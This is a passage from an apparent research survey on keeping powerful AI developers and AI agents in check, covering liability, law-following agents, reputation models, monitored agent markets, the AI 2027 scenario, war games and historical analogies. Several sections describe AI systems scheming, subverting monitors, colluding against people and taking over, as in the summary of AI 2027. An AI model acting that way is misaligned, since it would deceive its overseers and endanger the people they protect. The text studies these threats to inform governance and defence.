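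This proposal does not require several developers. The game treats all AIs as one player, and Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI might have no equals. The proposal depends on a state strong enough to make companies honour contracts with AIs they would rather delete. An AI that became too strong to fear a war or benefit from trade could ignore such a state. The rights would also do little to restrain a dominant company with a perfectly obedient AI, because that AI would never need protection from its owner.

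### Making the owner pay

Liability can work even if the agent doesn't value anything, because it falls on the company that built or ran the agent. If an agent forges the deed to a family's farmland, the family can sue that company, which then has a reason to prevent another forgery.

Liability works well for harms that the company can afford to pay for, but it is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose $10 million of testing would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The testing saves $20 million in expected damages, so a company that would have to pay in full will do it. A company with only $200 million can't lose more than that, so the testing saves it just $4 million. It does better to skip the tests and risk bankruptcy.

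Compulsory insurance could correct part of this, because an insurer with more capital would charge careless companies more. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes risk-based premiums among its proposals. Insurance can't cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurers too.

It may also be hard to find the right defendant. One company's agent might collect the land records, another's might summarise them, and a third's might file the forged deed. Each company might then blame the other two. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and propose rules for sharing responsibility among those involved. Salib and Goldstein doubt that rules aimed only at people will be enough once AIs act without human oversight.

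Liability works only where a state's courts can collect damages. Having several developers would help. Engineers from a rival company could testify about what a careful developer would have done, and a court could close one company without depriving every hospital of AI. With one dominant developer, liability depends on whether that developer still obeys court orders. If it does, it may be a better defendant than a start-up because it can afford to pay damages. But the threat of a ruinous penalty would not be credible if the government relied on the developer for its own work.

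### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The Institute for Law and AI's *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes building agents that refuse to break important laws even when their owners order them to, especially in government and other high-stakes settings. A refusal prevents the harm, whereas liability makes the owner pay after it has happened. This matters most when the harm would be irreversible or the person giving the order also controls the courts. The owner loses the use of an agent that would do anything he asked. The agent has nothing to lose, and whether it refuses depends entirely on how its developer trained it.

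Kulveit and colleagues warned that a state with automated forces would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing an order. Law-following agents could restore some of the protection those refusals offer. A president who wanted to cancel an election would first have to retrain the agents, replace them or change the law, and each would take time and involve other people.

It can be hard for an AI agent to decide what the law requires. A forged deed is an easy case, but suppose a ministry seizes families' farmland under an emergency decree, and their lawyers argue that the decree is unconstitutional. The ministry's agent has to act before a court rules. If it accepts the ministry's view, it gives the families no protection. If it relies on its own reading of the constitution, the company that trained it gains some of the power of a judge. If it refuses whenever there is a serious dispute,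 anyone with a good lawyer could stop the government from acting.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest using AI judges for contracts between agents. The judge would compare the finished work with the contract's terms, and the buyer's payment would go through only if the work passed. An agent might try to trick the judge, so the researchers want independent bodies to provide the judges and test them strictly.

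The problem becomes more serious if AIs also draft statutes and advise the officials who enforce them. An agent could then obey the law perfectly while the law drifted away from what people wanted. If one developer's model drafted the rules, followed them and judged disputes about them, a single flaw could affect all three steps. Using models from different developers would help only if the models had different flaws. People would need to keep the final say over the law and understand it well enough to use that power.

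Competition between developers threatens this proposal, because customers who want to break the law can move to a developer that lets them. A state would have to impose the requirement on every developer. It would also need independent inspectors, since a company could claim its agents follow the law while giving its own executives a version that doesn't. If one company dominated, its agents would refuse its illegal orders only as long as it chose to train them that way. A dominant government could change the law to get what it wanted.

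### Reputations that agents can abandon

Reputation can punish an agent without a court, because customers who learn that it cheats can go elsewhere. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, ask whether this is enough when an agent can take its customers' money and come back under another name. Developers are already designing systems in which this could happen. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a public identifier and a record of its ratings, but doesn't link the identifier to a verified person or company.

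In their model, an agent handles an amount of business v in each period. It earns a fee f on each unit if it is honest, or it can steal a fraction θ of the business and start again. A better reputation brings a larger v. The agent's discount factor is β. If reputations change very slowly, honest work is worth fv/(1 − β), while theft brings θv immediately, plus the value of the new identity and minus the cost of setting it up. Neither of those last two amounts depends on v. As reputation brings in more business, the temptation to steal therefore grows if

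θ > f/(1 − β).

In the main numerical example, an agent can steal 70% of the business and earns a 6% fee. At β = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the agent's temptation to steal grows with its reputation. At β = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.2, so reputation makes the agent safer.

Suppose setting up a new identity costs 50. The following table compares honest work with theft for several agents:

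| β | Current business per period | New identity's business per period | Value of honest work | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 | 600 | 655 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,200 | 661 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 2,360 |

The agent in the first two rows is honest while it is small but steals if its business exceeds about 446. Its record of good service is accurate but a poor guide to what it will do with a larger sum. In the last row, even a patient agent steals, because it wins enough business under its new identity to make further thefts worthwhile. The 2,360 includes the proceeds of those later thefts.

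A new name is not an advantage in itself. Gatta and colleagues find that letting an agent keep its old name after a theft, and with it part of its track record, generally makes theft profitable in more situations than forcing it to restart. The weakness is how easily an agent can return and how quickly it can rebuild its track record. Banning the owner would be a stronger punishment, but it requires knowing who the owner is.

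A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals can make up for a weak reputation. If the agent in the second row has to post a deposit of 200, it loses 6 per period because it can't invest the money elsewhere. Honest work is then worth 540 and stealing about 455, so the agent stays honest. But honest agents also have to lock up their money, and Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit can lead them to put less effort into their work. The scheme also needs someone who can hold the deposit and reliably decide whether the agent stole.

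The model covers theft from customers, who notice the loss. Reputation would be less useful against harm to outsiders, since customers may remain satisfied with an agent that pollutes a river unnoticed. Reputation may also fail near the end of an agent's working life. If the owner plans to replace the agent next month and nobody can trace it to him, neither has much future business to protect.

Reputation depends more than the other mechanisms on having several developers, because customers impose the penalty by leaving. A strong state isn't essential for this, although a state that verified owners would make it much harder for them to return after a theft. If a single company supplied every agent, customers might complain after each theft but would still come back, because v would no longer depend on the company's reputation.

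### A market designed for oversight

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these measures in a plan for a world where general intelligence emerges from a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that no member could have produced alone. One agent divides up the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends.

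They expect many such groups because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and using the most capable model for every task would waste money. Safety tests that examine one agent at a time could miss the danger. There might be no clear moment when a group becomes generally intelligent, or a better system for assigning tasks might suddenly increase what existing agents can do together. The agents could also hire people for jobs they can't do themselves.

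The plan would place the agents in a controlled market with monitored links to the outside world. Each agent would need a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner. This would close the loophole that Gatta and colleagues describe, unless owners could hide behind a series of shell companies. Before taking on a high-stakes task, the agent would post a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. The market could also revoke the agent's identity, in which case the owner would lose the business as well as the deposit.

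Investigators could trace a harmful result through a tamper-resistant record of each agent's decisions. Automatic "circuit breakers", like those that pause trading on a stock exchange, would slow or stop activity if a group of agents suddenly acquired an unusual share of the computing power. Agents would also pay for smaller harms to others. For example, an agent would pay a higher fee for filling a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, which make searches slower and less accurate for everyone.

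Tomašev and colleagues identify several weaknesses in their own proposal. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but any link that lets them do so could also let them escape. People could check important decisions, but agents might produce too many for them to review. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless owners could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for agents with a safety certificate. And agents could collude without exchanging messages. Pricing algorithms, for instance, can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market.

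A group of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than thoughts. This is plausible for fraud, where the transaction itself causes the harm, but less convincing when the harm comes from many innocent-looking steps. One agent might order laboratory equipment, another design an experiment and a third arrange the shipping, and no single step would reveal that the group was making a weapon. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns in which agents work together, but this is still only a proposal, and they recommend starting with small, narrow prototypes.

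They also rely on safeguards failing for different reasons. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four depend on the same AI model, the figure could be closer to one in ten. The paper notes that copies of one model may coordinate especially well because their goals are similar. This would help them work together efficiently, but it would also help them collude.

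This proposal, more clearly than the others here, needs both several developers and a strong public authority. With several developers, the market can expel one company's agents and keep working, and it has a choice of inspectors. The authority has to verify owners, seize deposits and stop business from moving to an unregulated market. If it governs only one country, agents may trade elsewhere, so the plan also calls for common international standards.

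The authority would be powerful, since it could see every transaction and shut out any agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards to keep private interests from capturing it, and taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power. Both would have to take effect before any company became dominant. Once one company owned most of the agents, its deposits would be small compared with its wealth, and expelling it would close most of the market. If the company also controlled the registry, it could use the same rules to freeze its rivals' deposits and cancel their agents' identities.

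## Scenarios and war games

A formal model can show what happens if safeguards against a dominant company come too late, but not how a real government might miss its chance to act. Scenario writers explore that question by working through events one at a time, and war game designers do so by having players make the decisions.

A good scenario shows that each step in a chain of events is possible and that each actor has a reason to take it. It also shows where a different choice would have changed the outcome. It can't show how likely the chain is. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true.

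A writer's definitions can also settle the outcome in advance. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue sorts AI futures by Aristotle's types of government. A single dominant AI is a monarchy or a tyranny, and a few competing powers are most likely an oligarchy. For Inoue, the most promising future is an "ecosystem" in which AIs and people depend on one another. But the definition of an ecosystem includes this dependence, so the analysis can't show whether it would last, which Mohseni doubts. Inoue acknowledges that all three futures are thought experiments that nobody can test empirically.

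Scenarios are more useful for a narrower question: at which step could rivals or institutions have restrained the AI, and what stopped them?

### Rival AIs that make a deal

*AI 2027* (2025) is the most widely discussed recent scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting again until the result seemed plausible. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of its rivals, including the Chinese company DeepCent. By late 2027, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does most of the company's AI research and is secretly misaligned. The story then splits into two endings.

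In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out, so it has little trouble with the law. Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but it has subverted the monitoring system.

Only DeepCent's AI understands what is happening, because it would do the same if it could. It could expose Agent-5, but instead the two AIs agree to support each other against people. Each warns its own government about the other country's weapons, and both governments respond by giving their AIs factories and a role in the military. In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two AIs, although people believe it will serve both countries, and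 it has no rival. In 2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Rivalry between the AIs fails to restrain them in this scenario because each gains more from a deal with the other than from siding with people. The rivalry between the two countries makes matters worse because it leads both to hand over their armies.

In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down. Staff cut off the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, then question isolated copies about the system's research. Unable to agree on a story, the copies tell contradictory lies, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Many copies of one AI provide no restraint while they can coordinate, but they can expose one another once people separate them.

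OpenBrain loses its lead by pausing. To protect the project, the president effectively closes the five next-largest American efforts and moves most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. So in the hopeful ending, the United States ends up with fewer developers, but the people in charge restrain each other. Some of them think about seizing power but worry that their allies would betray them. Every committee member can read the others' conversations with the AI, and fear of whistleblowers helps ensure that both parties get equal access to the AI before an election.

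China's leaders fare worse, because having a powerful AI of its own protects a country only if the AI is on its side. Their AI, DeepCent-2, offers to betray them to the American system in return for a share of the resources in space. In 2030, the two systems bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

Much in these endings depends on small events, such as a committee vote that would have been tied if one member had voted the other way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. According to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nobody associated with the scenario is even 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive within twenty years.

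### Whether defenders would keep up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to the scenario in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and discussed it with other researchers. Buterin sets aside whether progress will be as fast as the scenario describes. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

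Buterin starts with the biological attack. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune responses by 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. An attacker could get around some of this by releasing the disease in many places and sending drones after the survivors. Buterin argues that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position, not that people would win such a war easily.

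He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software companies could use AI to find their own bugs before release, and people could have a personal AI that warns them of manipulation. If the crucial decisions were made within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, officials and engineers to have one.

These defences work only if local bodies outside the leading AI's control run physical security, if that AI can't disable their systems at once, and if it can't convince people that they need no protection. Buterin therefore thinks it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and trust it to be aligned, because nobody could respond if it were misaligned. He wants technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, but he doesn't favour speeding up the most advanced AI to achieve this.

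Kokotajlo agrees that relying on a single dominant AI is a mistake, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. His main objection is that in the race ending, the AIs building the defences would all be misaligned and working together. They could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson suggests that OpenBrain's staff could test for this by asking human experts for the fifty best ideas and checking whether the AI had missed an obvious one. Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would agree on what an omission meant, since it could also reflect an honest difference in priorities.

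Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind a defender can be and still stop a takeover. Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Davidson answers that a takeover needs physical infrastructure that could take years to build, so six months might not matter much. If he is right, a single company that solves alignment could protect everyone even if it isn't in the lead.

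The most important disagreement is about whether misaligned AIs would side with each other. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, expects them to overthrow humanity and divide the world's resources. Davidson asks why none of them would make a deal with people instead. Suppose three AIs plan to take a third each. If people could credibly offer one of them half, it would do better to expose the other two. It would also have reason to distrust the other two, since they are already breaking the law and lying, whereas people have courts that they are committed to upholding.

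Finnveden doubts that people would offer so much, although Davidson points out that an AI with little use for extra resources might accept far less. A harder problem is that once AIs are far more capable than us, we might not be able to tell which one is telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, adds that people couldn't verify or enforce their side of the bargain. The AIs might not need to trust each other if they could build something like Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement. Davidson's argument therefore seems strongest early on, while courts still work and people can check an accusation. It favours making such offers before anyone needs them.

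Buterin's reply shows that the "race" ending leaves out a serious obstacle. It doesn't show that anyone would build the defences in time, and Kokotajlo has challenged him to write a scenario in which that happens. Having more companies may not be enough either, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, as the researcher Abram Demski notes in the same discussion.

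### Failures without a conspiracy

In two older and influential stories, the AIs never need to make a deal. In the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. For example, a police force that aims to reduce reported crime might end up discouraging people from reporting it. Institutions fail to correct the problem because they rely on the same figures, which keep improving. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, although no AI has attacked them.

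In the second part, training produces some AIs that seek influence and behave well because this gets them more of it. Courts and competitors restrain these AIs as long as society can punish them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once. Each AI can see that nobody can enforce the rules any longer, so they can all stop obeying at about the same time without planning it. In this scenario, having many AIs helps only if they don't all respond to the crisis in the same way.

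Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a "production web", a scenario in which companies automate their management because those that do earn more. They increasingly trade with one another, and their boards can no longer tell whether the resulting activity benefits people. By the time everyone realises that it doesn't, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. They slowly use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

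In the riverside example, ten AI-run companies might each lawfully buy a tenth of the water. The farms would dry out without any theft for a court to punish. An eleventh company wouldn't help, because it would need water too, and a company that stopped buying would leave more for the other nine. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it would continue even if any one participant dropped out.

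The production web is a precursor of gradual disempowerment, and Davidson's objection that honest AIs would warn their owners early enough for them to ask for a common rule applies to both. A limit on the total water the ten companies could take would save the farms. In Critch's story, restraint depends on an authority that can bind every competitor. A merger of all ten companies could also end the competition for water, but the families would then have to hope that the merged company valued their farms.

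### One Western project or several

Scenarios about governments often treat the number of developers as something states can choose. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) sets out eight futures in which development may be centralised or decentralised. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

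The first two are mainly about which country gains power, and we can't infer from a country's lead whether its own citizens can restrain the developer. In "The Corked Bottle", restraint succeeds, but it requires an accident large enough to frighten several developers and small enough for society to survive. All of them also have to stop, because one that kept going in secret could gain a large lead.

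Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful comparison. It considers three effects of merging the West's AGI projects into one.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps by less than expected. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

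The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the West would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling the West's chips cut its time to 18 months, its lead would grow from six months to twelve, and it could pause for longer without falling behind. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and finished in 24 months, the lead would be six months again, and everyone would have six months less to prepare. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

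Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. A single project would have no rival with the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct, such as leaders secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

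The main security advantage of one project is that it has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would be a more tempting target, so China might try harder to steal its models. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals and smaller states than from China.

They conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but they stress that this is very uncertain. They reject the view that a merger is inevitable. They also consider whether good design could solve the main problem. For example, the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. They object that a single project could drop such rules once it was powerful enough, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

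A stronger objection is that several careless developers may be more dangerous than one careful one. In Armstrong's model, merging teams usually reduces the risk of disaster, and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a merger helps OpenBrain recover after its pause. Forethought relies on regulation to control racing between companies, which requires a government that can regulate the companies but isn't tempted to take them over. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs a higher risk of dictatorship against a higher risk of losing control of AI, and the note gives no numbers for either.

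### What players do

War games can test whether people in these positions would behave as scenario writers expect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from running a game called Intelligence Rising 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing sanctions or proposing a treaty, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. The teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes every team loses.

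Several patterns recurred:

- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.
- Companies told governments that they put safety first but often neglected it internally.
- Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
- Espionage was widespread, and governments usually reacted late.
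- Cooperation was difficult and usually came about only after a government intervened from above, for example by nationalising a company.

The military attacks are a form of counter-force, so rivals did restrain each other, but at the risk of a major war. The facilitators grew more worried about such a war over the years. They also came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and non-democratic governments survive. The last pattern is some evidence against Forethought's verdict, since it suggests that independent companies rarely hold back until a government takes charge.

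These findings are much weaker evidence than 43 independent experiments would be. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the games and report frequencies in words such as "often" and "generally". Most groups included people who already worked on AI or were training to, which made the play better informed but less representative of real cabinets and boardrooms. Games lasted under five hours on average, and players who started a war near the end did not have to deal with its lasting consequences.

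Whether teams finish together also depends partly on how the designers set up the research choices, so frequent ties don't show whether real development will stay multipolar. No one plays the AI. The facilitator decides how safe an advanced system is, so the game can show how governments and companies restrain each other but not whether they could restrain a misaligned AI.

A later series of exercises focused on the American government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players recommended a response to the arrival of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Players who believed that the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. A belief in winner-take-all development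 could therefore weaken the checks within a state even if the belief is false.

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, leaving aside whether and when it will arrive.

### Where the scenarios divide

The speed of progress matters in nearly all of these scenarios. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin observed, as Davidson does, that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. The worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets its discoverer make the next ones before anyone else. At the other extreme, the Centre for Future Generations describes a "Plateau" scenario in which AI becomes useful but never reaches general intelligence. Employers and customers would then keep most of their leverage. Slow progress would give Buterin's defenders more time, but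 it wouldn't prevent Critch's production web, which could develop over decades.

Wider access to advanced AI gives a would-be ruler more opponents and gives people a better chance of having an aligned AI as an ally. But it also gives attackers the technology, and each new competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down.

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether AIs can bargain with one another. If they can make binding agreements that people can't detect or join, adding rivals may only add parties to the deal. If they can't, people might be able to turn one against another, as OpenBrain's researchers did with the isolated copies of Agent-4. But in Christiano's story, the AIs all stop obeying at once without any agreement, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on turning them against one another.

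Finally, states have to act while they still can. In "The Corked Bottle", an accident persuades them to act. In Intelligence Rising, they tend to respond to the last crisis while the technology advances, and Critch's companies may cause no crisis until it is too late. Waiting for a clear warning could work against a clumsy AI whose first crimes are visible, but not against one like Agent-5, which would give no such warning until it had won.

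## Historical cases of dominance and of restraint

Historical cases show what real rulers, companies and armies did when one side gained a large advantage, and what followed over decades. In a written scenario, by contrast, the writer decides how the characters respond to a new power, and a war game lasts only a few hours. The cases below include some in which a small force came to dominate much larger ones and others in which weaker parties held back a stronger one.

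### Small armies with many allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who ruled the largest empire in the Americas. They collected a ransom for him, killed him anyway, and took the Inca capital about a year after capturing him.

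In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk about his earlier writing on the subject, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue against a simple model of takeover, in which anyone who wants to rule the world must first become stronger than everyone else combined. Under that model, only a great power, or an actor that grew much faster than the rest of the world for a while, could come close. Kokotajlo responds that Cortés and Pizarro had a minute fraction of the resources of the empires they defeated. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

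Steel armour, guns and especially horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in open battle, but Kokotajlo doesn't think this was enough to conquer Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have succeeded if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He gives much of the credit to the Spaniards' experience in strategy and diplomacy. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor hostage. By the same reasoning, an AI might not need fantastic weapons to take over, only an advantage in planning and persuasion about as large as Cortés's.

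The size of that advantage is hard to judge because much of the evidence for the Spaniards' cunning comes from their own letters and memoirs. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that these accounts present the conquest as a just war and make the native people look childlike.

By Kokotajlo's own figure, local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. The case partly fits the simple model, because the winning side may well have been the stronger one. But the model doesn't explain how a small group within the winning coalition could end up ruling all of it. Pizarro also benefited from division, since he arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother.

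The Spaniards also had rivals among themselves. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force larger than Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and persuaded most of his men to join the war against the Aztecs. This precedent weighs against expecting one powerful AI to protect people from another.

Matthew Barnett was among those who objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac during the war. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't have reduced an empire's strength by more than about 90%. He argued that a small force that could take over a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could still take over one 1,000 times its size without it. Barnett seems to have thought that a society that loses nine people in ten loses much more than nine tenths of its strength, because it can no longer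 organise itself. Kokotajlo also noted that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

Kokotajlo once limited his claim to periods of chaos and disruption, but dropped the limit after reading three history books. The limit seems worth keeping, because the Inca empire had just fought a civil war and the Aztecs lost an emperor to smallpox within months of his taking power. A small force can cause some of the chaos itself, as Cortés did, but it can't count on an epidemic to weaken its opponent.

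People would build and test an AI, knowing from the start that it might be dangerous, whereas the Spaniards arrived unannounced and the Aztecs had little time to work out what they wanted. On the other hand, an AI might be able to copy itself, which Cortés couldn't do, and its opponents might not have years to learn from their mistakes, as his did. Later Inca armies did better against cavalry once they were used to horses, but by then the armies were much smaller.

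### A company that played states against each other

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested adding Robert Clive of the East India Company. The Company resembles an AI developer more closely than a band of soldiers does, because it was a private firm with shareholders and a head office. It received its charter from the English crown in 1600 and spent most of the next 150 years trading.

In 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company fought the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 troops against an army many times larger. He had made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his soldiers out of the battle and took the throne afterwards. The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. In 1765, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, so Indian taxpayers now paid for its mostly Indian army, which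 went on to conquer much of the rest of the country.

Several Indian states were strong enough to resist the British East India Company, but they also fought one another. When the Company went to war with the southern state of Mysore in 1790, Hyderabad and the Marathas, a powerful confederacy in western and central India, joined on the Company's side. The three victors divided half of Mysore's territory among themselves. The Company ended Mysore's independence in 1799 and then defeated the Marathas in wars that ended in 1805 and 1818. Hyderabad kept its ruler but had to accept the Company's troops and let the Company direct its foreign policy.

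The Marathas had every reason to fear that the East India Company would turn on them next, but they still joined it against Mysore. Mysore was a familiar enemy next door, and the Company probably looked like one more ally of convenience. This case counts against the hope, which Hanson and Grace share, that the powerful will refuse to rob others for fear of being next. Ten AI developers, or ten AIs, could likewise mistake the one that will outgrow the rest for an ally of convenience.

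The British state eventually restrained the Company. In 1773, the Company was close to bankruptcy, and Parliament lent it money in return for some control over how it governed. In 1784, Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a government board. It ended the Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813, made it stop trading altogether in 1833, and transferred its territories to the crown in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

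The Company tried to win political influence at home, as Kokotajlo thinks an AI company might. Members of Parliament owned its shares, and some of its employees came home rich enough to buy seats of their own. This slowed Parliament but did not stop it, because the Company needed Parliament to renew its charter and cover its debts, and its directors lived in London, where the authorities could reach them. A developer that depends on a state's courts and electricity grid is in a comparable position, but an AI that had escaped its developer would not be.

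Even so, 101 years passed between Plassey and the end of Company rule. During the famine of 1769–70, which killed a large part of Bengal's population, the Company kept collecting taxes. Parliament brought the Company under control mainly for British reasons, and Indians then lived under the British crown until 1947. A government that takes charge of a dominant AI developer might likewise solve its own problem without helping the people the developer had harmed.

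### The American nuclear monopoly

Between the summer of 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had just won a world war and had by far the largest economy. If a technological lead were enough for domination, this should have been a good opportunity.

The American nuclear monopoly was less useful than it looks. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and nobody could be confident that these would defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. Soviet troops in central Europe could have advanced west in response to an attack. The American public wanted its soldiers home, and few officials wanted to start a war against a recent ally. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States flew in food and coal instead of using its monopoly to force the roads open.

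The Soviet army was a social constraint, but the reluctance of American voters and officials came largely from their own values. A misaligned AI with the same lead would face only social constraints.

The American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union ran a huge programme of its own and spies gave it detailed information about the American bomb. In July 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A leader that misjudges its lead by four years may take risks it would otherwise avoid, or miss the chance to make an agreement while it still has something to offer.

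The United States did try to make an agreement. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators. No country could use a veto to protect violators. The authority would have been close to a singleton for one technology. The United States promised to give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

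According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American report on which Baruch built relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it would work only if the Soviet Union cooperated. Baruch asked the Soviet government to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept the bomb. Soviet negotiators wanted the United States to disarm first. Neither side could be sure that the other would keep its promise after getting what it wanted. Mohseni finds the same problem between people and a stronger AI.

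In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examine the policy debates of 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government might endorse a plan because it expects its rival to reject it and take the blame. This is a reason not to count public endorsements of AI control as commitments. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect secrecy to play an important role.

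Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The UN's atomic commission dissolved in 1952 without an agreement, but the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, implemented several partial controls. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty and argues that AI agreements should make doing so politically easier. It also cites the later SALT treaties on nuclear weapons as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate.

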